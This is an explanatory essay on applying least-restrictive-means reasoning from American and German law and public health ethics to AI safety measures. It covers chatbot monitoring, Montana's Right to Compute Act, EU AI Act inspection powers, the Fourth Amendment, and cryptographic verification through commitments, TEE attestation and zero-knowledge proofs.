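# Least-restrictive-means reasoning applied to AI safety measures

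## What does the least-restrictive-means rule require?

The least-restrictive-means rule, a principle of constitutional law and ethics, requires anyone who limits people's freedom or privacy for a good end to choose the measure that limits them least while still achieving that end. American courts apply one version to laws that burden fundamental rights, German courts apply another to state interference with basic rights, and writers on public health ethics use a third to judge quarantines and screening programmes. The rule is relevant to artificial intelligence because many AI safety proposals involve monitoring the people who use a model, the firms that build it, or the operators of the data centres where it is trained.

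A company that runs a chatbot might want to catch users who ask for help with a biological weapon. It could store every conversation in readable form for staff to search at any time. Or it could run an automatic filter over each conversation as it happens, send the flagged ones to a human reviewer and leave the rest unread. The first design is a small instance of pervasive monitoring, the continuous collection of readable information about all users, developers or machines, whether or not anyone suspects them. Both designs serve the same purpose, so the company can use the rule to choose between them if someone can say how well each one works.

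### The steps

1. Name a legitimate aim. Here it is keeping people from getting help with biological weapons. "Reducing risk" would be too vague, since almost any measure serves it.
2. Show that the proposed measure serves the aim. An archive that nobody ever searches would fail at this point.
3. List the alternatives, including milder versions of the measure itself, such as an archive that deletes itself after a week.
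4. Strike out every alternative that achieves the aim less well than the proposed measure. This is the equal-effectiveness condition.
5. Rank what remains by its burden on people's rights, and take the lightest.

E(m) is how well a measure m achieves the aim, and B(m) is the burden it puts on rights. A proposed measure m fails the rule if some alternative m′ is at least as effective and less burdensome, that is, if E(m′) ≥ E(m) and B(m′) < B(m). If every less burdensome alternative is also less effective, m passes, however great its burden.

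Most disputes are about the fourth step. The filter rules out the archive only if it catches as much. The company might object that a patient user can spread a dangerous request over ten innocent-looking conversations, and that an archive lets staff check old chats when they learn of a new trick. A critic can answer that nobody reads millions of conversations, so staff would search the archive with software much like the filter, and the archive's only advantage would be that they could search past conversations. That may still be a real advantage, but its size depends on detection rates, which someone would have to measure.

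### American law

The phrase that American lawyers quote comes from *Shelton v. Tucker*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case, Arkansas passed a series of anti-integration measures in 1958. One required every teacher at a state-supported school or college to file a yearly affidavit naming every organisation they had belonged to or regularly contributed to in the past five years. B. T. Shelton, who had worked for the Little Rock schools for twenty-five years and belonged to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, refused to file, and the district did not renew his contract.

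In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that required every teacher to disclose all their organisational ties, including any church they supported. The justices accepted that a state may look into the fitness of the teachers it hires, but found the law too broad. Arkansas could have put all its questions to only certain teachers, asked all teachers about only certain ties, or asked how many organisations each teacher belonged to and how much time those took up. Justice Stewart wrote that a court must view such breadth "in the light of less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose."

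The four dissenters thought the less drastic means would work less well. Justice Frankfurter went through the narrower questions one by one, arguing that a teacher's estimate of his hours is harder to check than a list of names and doesn't show what kind of activity he spends them on. Justice Harlan granted that a narrower inquiry would show more respect for privacy, but he did not see how officials could word a question in advance to get only relevant answers. This was an argument about the equal-effectiveness condition, although nobody in the case called it that. The majority wanted alternatives that would serve the same *basic* purpose, while the dissenters expected them to achieve everything the broad question could. Frankfurter's point about checking the answers is fair, and the majority did not respond to it.

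A year later, in *Louisiana v. NAACP* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read *Shelton* to mean that regulation in this area must be "highly selective". The rule is now part of strict scrutiny, the standard that American courts apply when a law burdens a fundamental right or sorts people by race or national origin. Courts presume the law invalid unless the government proves that it serves a compelling interest, that it is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive way of achieving the interest exists. The standard is severe, but Adam Winkler's 2006 count of federal decisions found that laws survived it more than 30% of the time. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), since overruled, the Court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the forced relocation of Japanese Americans.

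The least-restrictive-means rule is easily confused with the looser narrow-tailoring test that the Court applied in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). The case concerned a New York City regulation that required performers in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technicians. The regulation controlled volume regardless of what anyone sang. The Court held that such a rule can be narrowly tailored without being the least restrictive means, as long as the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it and it is not substantially broader than necessary. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that the city should use the least intrusive means, such as enforcing its existing noise ordinance. A week later, *Board of Trustees v. Fox* extended the looser test to a state university's restriction on commercial activity. The Court said that an appeals court had been wrong to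 require the least restrictive means, and that government decision-makers may choose among narrowly tailored means.

*Ward*'s test mainly compares a regulation with having no regulation, whereas the least-restrictive-means rule compares it with the best alternative. If a state ordered chatbot companies to keep readable archives, and *Ward*'s test governed the order, the state could defend the order by pointing to the plotters whom nobody would otherwise catch. Under the stricter rule, that defense would not be enough if a filter would catch the same plotters.

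### The German test of necessity

In German constitutional law, the least-restrictive-means rule is the necessity (*Erforderlichkeit*) test, the third of four. A court asks, in order, whether a measure has a legitimate purpose and whether it is suitable, necessary, and appropriate. A measure fails the necessity test if a milder one would be equally effective. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) applied the tests in this order in its decision on pandemic restrictions.

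The nearest legal parallel to the readable archive is the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 125, 260* (2010), a judgment on a law that made telecommunications companies store the traffic data of practically everyone in Germany for six months. Traffic data show who contacted whom, when, for how long and, for mobile phones, from where, but not what people said. The obvious milder alternative was "quick freeze", in which companies preserve a person's data only once a concrete reason arises (Federal Constitutional Court, *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form*, an older English version of the judgment). Quick freeze spares everybody else, but it cannot recover records a company has already deleted. The Court did not find any less restrictive means that would allow similarly comprehensive investigation, so the storage counted as necessary.

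A measure can be the least intrusive one that works and still be unlawful. The data retention law passed the necessity test, but the court then weighed the law's burden against its benefit. At this last step, the court demanded strict rules on data security, access, use and legal remedies, which the law lacked. *Federal Constitutional Court Finds Data Retention Unconstitutional* (Schweda, 2010) reports that the judges declared the provisions invalid. The court also held that the state may never record the whole of its citizens' exercise of their freedoms, even if no less intrusive measure would work.

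Although private firms stored the data, the Federal Constitutional Court also attributed the intrusion to the state, because the state had ordered the storage and left the firms no discretion. Constitutional versions of the rule bind governments, so the rule applies to a chatbot company that keeps an archive on its own initiative only as a matter of ethics, unless a statute extends the duty to it.

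### Public health ethics

The most directly useful ethical version of the rule here comes from public health. *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) sets five conditions for overriding values such as liberty or privacy to protect health: the policy must be effective, proportionate and necessary, it must infringe those values as little as possible, and officials must justify it publicly. The paper illustrates necessity with tuberculosis. If paying patients to finish their treatment works as well as locking them up, officials should pay them. Those who favour detention carry the burden of moral proof, but they need not try the alternatives first. A good-faith belief that detention is necessary, backed by supportable reasons, is usually enough.

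Screening programmes resemble the chatbot case because they also examine many people to find a few. Childress and colleagues prefer selective screening to universal screening, and voluntary to mandatory, whenever the less restrictive programme achieves the goal. They reject screening a whole society for HIV, even if it is voluntary, but readily accept mandatory screening of donated blood.

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement are the same condition, and that it applies less widely than people suppose. They imagine an education campaign that yields 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of moral burden, and a quarantine that yields 20 for 10. The campaign has a much better ratio, but the rule gives it no priority because the two measures are not equally effective. In the notation above, E is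 10 for the campaign and 20 for the quarantine, while B is 1 and 10, so neither measure rules out the other. Some writers soften the condition. Nancy Kass, whom Allen and Selgelid quote, asks only that the gentler option not reduce the benefits significantly. The strict rule leaves open how much effectiveness one may give up for privacy.

The rule also gives no guidance when nobody knows whether the alternatives work equally well. Allen and Selgelid doubt that the party proposing the heavier measure should always have to prove its case, since people can also be harmed while others wait for proof. Someone who claims that a milder measure would work should provide evidence as well. That seems right, and it applies to both sides of arguments about AI monitoring, where critics tend to propose untried alternatives, and officials tend to dismiss them, without evidence.

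The ranking should compare particular designs, because the name of a measure doesn't settle how restrictive it is. Taxes generally restrict people less than bans, but Allen and Selgelid point out that a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks is in effect a ban. Similarly, a filter that flags a third of all conversations and sends them to the police may well burden people more than an archive that two employees can open with a court order.

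### Restrictive and intrusive

So far, "burden" has covered both restriction and intrusion. A measure is restrictive when it limits what people may do, and intrusive when it exposes what they do. Childress and colleagues argue that officials should seek the least restrictive alternative when a policy infringes autonomy, and the least intrusive one when it infringes privacy.

The two rankings, by restriction and by intrusion, can conflict. Suppose a government worries that a model could help people design pathogens. Banning the model would stop millions of harmless uses, but enforcing the ban would reveal very little about the people who would have used it. If the government instead let anyone use the model but required the provider to log every word, it would forbid almost nothing but expose almost everything users did with the model. The ban is more restrictive and the logged service is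 more intrusive, so neither can be called "the lightest burden" until someone decides how to weigh restriction against intrusion. Childress and colleagues think no fixed order of priority between liberty, privacy and public health is plausible, and leave the weighing to particular circumstances. Sometimes a third option avoids the problem by being both less restrictive and less intrusive. An open service with a well-designed filter might be one, if the filter works.

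Intrusion can also restrict what people do. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that an Arkansas teacher who must report his associations to the people who control his job will avoid any that might displease them. The German judges wrote that a diffuse feeling of being watched keeps people from using their rights freely. A user who knows that strangers may read his conversations with a chatbot may stop asking it about his illness or his politics, even though no rule forbids it.

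### Five measures of intrusion

Restriction is fairly easy to describe, because one can list what people may no longer do, but intrusion needs a finer scale. The 2010 German judgment provides most of that scale, because the court repeatedly refers to the same features of the system in its reasoning.

The court viewed the law more favourably because the data stayed with many separate companies and the state had no direct access to it. The court also wanted a judge to approve most requests in advance.

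The law excluded the content of communications, but the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that analysts could still infer a good deal about that content, and about a person's political ties and weaknesses, from the pattern of contacts alone.

**Whether a person is identifiable**

German case law strictly bars the state from stockpiling personal data for undefined purposes, at least if the data isn't anonymized. The state needs a reason of some weight even to link an IP address to a subscriber's name.

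The court considered six months a very long time to keep the records, and barely proportionate. People had to be able to trust that the records would then be deleted.

The court required authorities to label retained data so that its origin stays visible, and to have a separate legal basis for using it for any new purpose. *Shelton* shows the risk of leaving reuse unrestricted. Arkansas let each school board handle the affidavits as it wished, and a member of the Capital Citizens Council testified that the group meant to obtain some of them and drive out teachers who supported organisations it disliked, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Urban League.

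Applied to the chatbot company, the five measures come out roughly as follows.

| Measure of intrusion | Readable archive | Filter that discloses flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees | Any employee with search access | Reviewers of flagged conversations |
| What they see | Every conversation in full | The flagged conversations, including false alarms |
| Identifiable person | Yes, if the archive keeps account names | Only after a flag, or later if reviewers first see text without names |
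| How long | As long as the company keeps the archive | Unflagged text need not outlast the check; flagged text stays until review ends |
| Other uses | Police requests, lawsuits, marketing | New targets, if someone changes what the filter looks for |

The filter does better on the first four rows if the company builds it as described. Its lead on the last row is less secure, because a software update could make it screen for something other than pathogens.

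### What needs checking

Allen and Selgelid add that the comparison works only between measures with the same specific goal. A quarantine and a supply of medicine both protect public health, but one slows the spread of a disease and the other treats the sick, so neither makes the other unnecessary. "AI safety" is as broad a label as "public health", and it covers at least three things that an overseer may want to check.

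Misuse by users is the chatbot case, where the information at stake is what people type. Dangerous capabilities are things a model could do in anyone's hands. An overseer can test the model for them without reading any user's conversations, but the tests may expose the developer's trade secrets. Undeclared large training runs concern regulators and rival states that want to know whether somebody is building a powerful model in secret. The evidence for these runs is in chips, electricity and compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Reading every chatbot conversation in the world would not uncover a hidden training run, so for that aim it fails at the second step, before anyone compares it with an alternative.

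## Which laws already apply the rule to AI safety measures?

Montana's Right to Compute Act and the European Union's AI Act both contain a version of the least-restrictive-means rule. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far a government can make companies monitor AI users, but it does not require the least intrusive means.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state and local restrictions on owning or lawfully using "computational resources" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the act covers laptops as well as data centres.

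"Narrowly tailored" alone would have left the strictness of the test unclear, since the Supreme Court used the same words for the looser test in *Ward*. The legislature addressed this by defining a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means." The placement is odd because an interest is an aim, while the less-restrictive-means rule applies to measures. Read literally, the definition implies that protecting people from engineered pathogens is not a compelling interest if there is a less restrictive way to do it. A court would probably treat the phrase as a condition on the measure.

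The definition also lists four interests that count as compelling: risk management policies for AI-run infrastructure, action against fraud and deception, protection from deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content, and action against nuisances from data centres. A lawyer for the state could argue that the legislature has already ruled out milder means for these four. An opponent could reply that the measure must still be narrowly tailored. Biological misuse and secret training runs are not on the list, but the list is open-ended.

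If Montana required a licence for training runs above a certain amount of compute, the state would have to defend it, because the act explicitly covers permits. Someone would surely ask why a duty to report the runs wouldn't be enough. It is less clear whether the act covers an order to keep readable archives of chatbot conversations. The act applies only to measures that restrict the common or intended use of computing resources, and users could still type whatever they liked. The company might argue that the storage duty is a "condition" on using its own servers, which the act also covers. But the legislature based the act on property and free expression, without mentioning privacy, so the act may not cover an intrusive measure that restricts nobody.

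The act imposes one safety duty of its own. An organisation that uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, even in part, must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying it if the system makes or substantially influences "consequential" decisions. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act doesn't define a consequential decision or require anyone to check the policy. The enacted text doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or an annual review, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says companies must have the first and conduct the second. The act's printed title shows that legislators struck out the words "requiring shutdown capabilities".

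The act doesn't specify who decides whether a milder measure would be good enough, or how to challenge a restriction. Presumably someone affected would sue and a court would decide. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government must provide evidence. The act also leaves unclear how well a milder measure has to work before the interest counts as "achieved". It does not affect federal law, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it.

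### States that followed or refused

In late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local lawmaking, counted five similar proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. The South Carolina and Virginia bills had neither failed nor advanced by then. Most of the five proposals follow a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, according to the center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026).

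New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on the right to compute, and its Senate sent a separate bill for further study in May 2026 instead of passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The bill rested partly on the state's constitutional right to privacy, which would have made it easier to use against intrusive measures. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that an Idaho proposal failed in committee.

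As of August 2026, a committee had approved Ohio's bill but the full House had not passed it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page. The bill closely resembles Montana's act, and even repeats an apparent error in the number of an international standard (4200 for 42001). But the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* defines a compelling interest more weakly, as one that "cannot be achieved without burdening" lawful computing. An agency could meet this definition by showing that some burden is unavoidable, without showing that its own measure is the least burdensome. Any requirement to show that would have to come from the phrase "narrowly tailored", which the bill doesn't define. The bill also exempts the state legislature, so it would not limit the monitoring laws the legislature could pass.

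Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute and support these laws, would count it as an infringement if, for example, a family needed special approval because its home server was too powerful. They also object to California's SB 1047, a vetoed AI safety bill, because it tied duties to the amount of compute. They grant that its thresholds were meant for only the largest developers. They want states to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity.

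That works well for fraud, where there is a victim and the conduct is already illegal, but less well for a hidden training run, because compute is among the few things an overseer could detect before anyone is harmed. Critics worry instead that the laws will mostly help large companies by stopping states and cities from regulating AI projects.

### Source code under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the rule to inspections of companies. Each member state has market surveillance authorities that check "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in policing and border control. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, an official online copy of the provision as amended to July 2026, these authorities get full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. They can get the source code only on a reasoned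 request that meets two conditions:

1. They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
2. Tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient."

Suppose an authority suspects that a border-control system wrongly flags travellers of one nationality more than others. It can start by running the system on test data and comparing the error rates. If that settles the question, the authority doesn't get to read the code. If the results don't match the documentation, so that nobody can tell which version of the system is actually running, the authority has a good case for reading it. This rule is stricter than the public health version, which doesn't require officials to try milder measures first.

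Article 74(13) also departs from the equal-effectiveness condition. In the notation used earlier, the strict rule excludes a source-code inspection only if E(documents) ≥ E(code). The article instead sets a fixed threshold, t, for the evidence needed to assess conformity. If E(documents) ≥ t, the authority may not inspect the code, even if doing so would reveal more. The company therefore gets more protection than under the strict rule.

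The protection mostly covers trade secrets. Training data can contain personal information about thousands of people, yet authorities can ask for it before trying anything else, subject to confidentiality duties and, for remote access, security safeguards. Judged by intrusion on the public, the order of access could well be backwards.

The authority that wants the code writes the request, so it is the first to judge whether the other checks were insufficient. Article 74 doesn't set a standard for insufficiency or require an independent body to approve the request. A provider that disagrees would presumably have to go to court.

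Authorities may not use this power much until the requirements for high-risk systems take effect, because before then there is little binding law to check the code against. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026).

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The European Commission and its AI Office enforce these rules directly, and their enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate from requests for documents to evaluations of the model, and then to orders to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for noncompliance.

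The sequence is less firm in the legal text than in his description. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers documents and information, and its *Article 92* covers evaluations, which the AI Office may open for either of two purposes.

| Power | What the regulator can obtain | Condition on milder checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 74(13), high-risk systems | Source code | Other checks exhausted or insufficient |
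| Article 91, general-purpose models | Documents and further information | None, but further information must be necessary to assess compliance |
| Article 92, to assess compliance | Access to the model, including source code | Information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient |
| Article 92, to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code | None |

Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models. To investigate one, the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives, but it need not request documents first. The office can also start an investigation without an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Christoph mentions such an alert as the trigger, but Article 92 refers to it only as a particular occasion for an investigation. Article 92 also does not require the Commission to try access through an application programming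 interface (API), which lets evaluators test a model remotely, before it asks for source code. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and the reasons for it, but a preliminary dialogue with the provider is optional.

The AI Act's explicit duty to try milder checks is strongest for ordinary high-risk products and absent where the possible harm is greatest. A reasonable argument for this is that a developer's documents may omit a dangerous capability the developer never tested for, and waiting for those documents takes time. Still, API access would often be enough to find such a capability, and the Act could have required the office to try it first. EU law's general principle of proportionality includes a necessity test much like the German one, so a provider could argue in court that the office should have tried a milder check first, even though Article 92 contains no such duty.

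The AI Office itself makes the first decision about whether information is "insufficient", and may be poorly equipped to do so. Christoph, writing before the powers applied, reported that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small and that even fewer independent evaluators were able to assess them. An office without time to test a model properly might accept weak documents or demand more access than it needs.

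### Monitoring users under the Fourth Amendment

In the United States, a law that made chatbot companies monitor their users' private conversations would be judged under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not contain the least-restrictive-means rule. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about text messages on a police officer's pager, the Supreme Court declined to hold that only the least intrusive search can be reasonable. Courts ask whether the government carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable.

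In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, De Mello Barreto (2025) applies this case law to AI, starting with the private search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that scans conversations on its own initiative doesn't violate it. The company must still comply with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which limits access to users' communications, with exceptions for consent and the ordinary course of business. But courts can treat the company's search as the government's own if the government encourages or takes part in it enough. The German judges reasoned similarly when they attributed compulsory data storage to the state.

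American law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they detect, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court relied on that difference, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." A law that required AI companies to report dangerous requests they found would probably be upheld for the same reason, though it might discourage them from looking.

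Compulsory record-keeping has a precedent in banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three reasons for the decision: the government could not access the records directly without legal process, the requirements concerned specific categories of transactions, and the records were clearly connected to legitimate law enforcement.

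The comparison with chatbots is limited because finding the relevant conversations takes far more private information, even though the category may be defined just as narrowly. A bank can tell that a payment exceeds a threshold from a single number. Software has to process the words of every conversation, including those about other subjects, to find the ones about building a weapon.

Bank records also had little protection of their own. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party such as a bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that principle. The case concerned the location records that phone companies collect, and the Court protected them even though a third party held them. De Mello Barreto takes three factors from the decision and applies them to AI:

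- **How revealing the information is.** Location records let police infer whom a person meets. A chatbot conversation can reveal intimate thoughts directly.
- **How much it covers.** The Court was concerned about 400 million phones and similar devices. ChatGPT gained 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.
- **Whether collection is inescapable and automatic.** This is the weakest of the three for AI users, because they choose to type each question, whereas a phone reports its location by itself. De Mello Barreto expects the difference to shrink as AI becomes part of ordinary work software.

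He concludes that blanket monitoring might be constitutionally suspect, but that *Carpenter* may not rule out every record-keeping law. This caution is sensible because *Shultz* was mainly about whether companies must keep and report records, while *Carpenter* was about the government obtaining them. A court could therefore uphold a duty to store conversations and still require a warrant to read them. Users would then have some protection from the police, but their conversations would still be stored.

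### De Mello Barreto's safeguards

De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that a monitoring law could add to those in the Bank Secrecy Act, while allowing that such extensive ones may prove unnecessary:

- Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.
- The law could forbid companies to pass on unflagged conversations in bulk.
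- Companies would delete the collected data after a set period, unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use the data for any purpose other than preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of other harms.
- Independent boards would review the monitoring to stop it from expanding.
- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

These cover four of the five measures of intrusion, but none hides a user's identity. A reviewer could see the account name beside every flagged conversation, including false alarms, unless the law also required companies to remove the name until someone confirmed the danger.

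The scanning requirement has a legal problem too. The court in *Rosenow* accepted the reporting law because companies were free not to search. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation, even only for signs of biological weapons, it would be mandating a search, and the government could probably no longer rely on the private search doctrine. It would then have to show that scanning millions of people's conversations without individual suspicion is reasonable. *Shultz* doesn't settle that question because it concerned records of transactions.

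De Mello Barreto's boards would monitor how the system is used once it is built. He doesn't say who should decide beforehand whether a narrower scan, or a purely voluntary one, would catch the same people. Under *Quon*, a court hearing a Fourth Amendment challenge would not have to insist on the narrower scan even if that scan caught the same people.

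## How can a computer prove what it ran without showing it?

De Mello Barreto's safeguards protect users only if companies follow them. A law can require a chatbot company to scan only for signs of catastrophic misuse and delete everything else, but users can't check that it does, because the scanning and deleting happen on servers they never see. The company could let an inspector watch, but the inspector would then see the conversations the safeguards are meant to keep private.

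Cryptographers and chip makers have tools that partly avoid this trade-off. A commitment ties a company to a piece of data without revealing it. An attestation is a chip's signed report of which software it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else.

### Commitments

A commitment depends on a hash function, a public recipe that turns any piece of data, from a single word to an entire AI model, into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one, so the string works as a fingerprint of the data.

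Suppose a regulator worries that an AI developer will rewrite its log of training runs before an inspection, and the developer doesn't want to publish the log. On 1 March the developer writes "Run 14 used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP" and publishes only the fingerprint of that sentence. In June the regulator asks about run 14. The developer hands over the sentence, and the regulator computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one from March. If the developer changed the 3 to a 1 in May, the fingerprints won't match.

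In the scheme as described so far, a competitor could discover the developer's sentence by guessing. They could fingerprint "Run 14 used 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP", then try 2 × 10²⁴, and so on until a fingerprint matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the sentence before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the number only to the regulator. The commitment is then c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, m is the sentence and r is the random number.

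A single fingerprint can also cover a whole log. For a log with four entries, the developer computes a fingerprint for each, h₁ to h₄, then combines them in pairs, h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), and publishes only the top value, H(h₁₂, h₃₄). To show that entry 3 was in the log, the developer hands over that entry with its random number, plus h₄ and h₁₂. The regulator computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the top value, and checks that it matches the published one. The other three entries stay hidden. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. Checking one entry out of a million takes only about twenty extra fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

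The commitment shows that the developer hasn't changed the log since March, but not that the log was accurate in March. A developer who wrote 1 instead of 3 from the start would still pass the check.

The fingerprint also has to cover every detail that distinguishes one model from another. A model is a very long list of numbers. If a scheme joins them without marking where each one ends, the lists "1, 23" and "12, 3" both become "123" and get the same fingerprint. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) warns that a similar problem could realistically arise if a company obscures the order of a model's values to hide its design. Two very different models could then share a fingerprint, even though the hash function works perfectly.

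### Attestation, step by step

An outsider can't tell whether a log is true without evidence from the machine that did the work. But whoever operates a server normally controls everything on it. Cloud companies run a program called a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can usually read the memory of each.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that no software can reach, so the hypervisor can still move the data but can't decrypt it. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer designs from Intel and AMD protect an entire virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has a similar mode. The largest models don't fit in a single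 TEE, so the processor and the AI chips attached to it have to verify each other and encrypt the traffic between them.

Encryption keeps the operator out, but an outsider also needs to know what is running inside. That is what attestation is for:

1. **The maker puts a secret key in the chip.** Each chip gets a different key during manufacture. The chip can use it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

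2. **The chip measures each piece of software as it loads.** A computer starts in stages. A small built-in program starts the firmware, which starts a bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), which runs the application. At each stage the chip takes the fingerprint of the new software and mixes it into a running total: R_new = H(R_old, H(software)). If the operator swaps in a kernel that secretly copies every conversation, its fingerprint differs, so the total differs as well. Nothing the operator loads afterwards can bring the old total back. Engineers call the total a measurement.

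3. **The chip signs a report.** An outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing the measurement, the versions of its firmware and that same random number, all signed with its key. Without the random number, the operator could replay a report from last week, when the machine was still running honest software.

4. **The outsider checks the report.** The signature must lead back to the chip maker's certificate. The random number must be the one the outsider sent, and the firmware must have no known security holes. Finally, the measurement must match the value that the company's published code would produce.

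5. **The outsider sends secrets only after the check.** A user's app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The owner of a model releases the key that unlocks it. A service that accepts data any earlier leaves a period in which nobody outside has confirmed what is running.

The chatbot company could use this to prove that it runs the filter and keeps no archive. It would publish the code of its service, and anyone could check, without reading any conversations, that a server had loaded that code. Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already described private AI services that work in a similar way.

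### What attestation leaves open

A valid report shows which code a genuine chip loaded, but the code itself may be bad. If the company's published program contains a line that sends every conversation to a second server, the chip will correctly report that it loaded that program. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI assistant inside a TEE rented from Amazon and confirms that the cloud machine loaded the right software. The assistant gets its answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, which runs outside the TEE, so every prompt reaches Anthropic although nothing has malfunctioned.

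Somebody has to read the code, and companies may not want to publish all of it. Keeping a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret may do little harm, since the program only multiplies and adds them. Withholding proprietary parts of the program is more serious, and the essay leaves open whether auditors could still judge the software without them.

The report also covers only the software loaded at launch. If the kernel has a security hole, an attacker could replace a program an hour later without changing the measurement. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces this risk with a small program that runs first, enforces a fixed configuration and adds the attestations of the attached AI chips to the report.

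A bigger gap is that an operator can start a second virtual machine on the same chip, with no filter, and the first one can't detect it because the trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the two apart. A user can therefore be fairly sure that his own conversation went through the filter, but an overseer can't be sure that everyone's did, and the people the filter is meant to catch would presumably use the unfiltered machine. Closing this gap requires accounting for every chip in a data centre, which is a separate and harder problem.

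### Zero-knowledge proofs

A standard example that needs no computer shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. Ann has two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. Ben is colour-blind and suspects that they are identical. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly in all of twenty rounds would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

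A zero-knowledge proof has to meet the same conditions. Someone making a true claim can convince the checker, someone making a false claim almost certainly fails, and the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Modern versions replace the rounds with a single file that anyone can check.

An AI model computes an output y = f(w, x) from a prompt x and its weights w through a very long series of multiplications and additions. A company first publishes a commitment to the weights, c = H(w, r). With each answer, it then sends a proof that it knows a w and an r such that H(w, r) = c and f(w, x) = y. A user who checks the proof knows that the answer came from the model the company committed to, perhaps one that an independent laboratory had tested, and not from a cheaper or less safe substitute. The weights stay secret. The company could also commit to a conversation and prove that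 its filter found nothing in it, which would give an overseer evidence that the filter ran without showing them the conversation.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on a chip maker's key, which is its great advantage over attestation. But the company has to see the conversation to produce the proof, so the proof hides it from the overseer but not from the company. A TEE can hide it from both.

The main obstacle is how much the proof slows the computation. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at "several orders of magnitude" (each a factor of ten), but cites no measurement for a particular model. At three orders of magnitude, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take 83 minutes to produce and prove. At four, it would take almost fourteen hours. Either would be too slow for a chat service.

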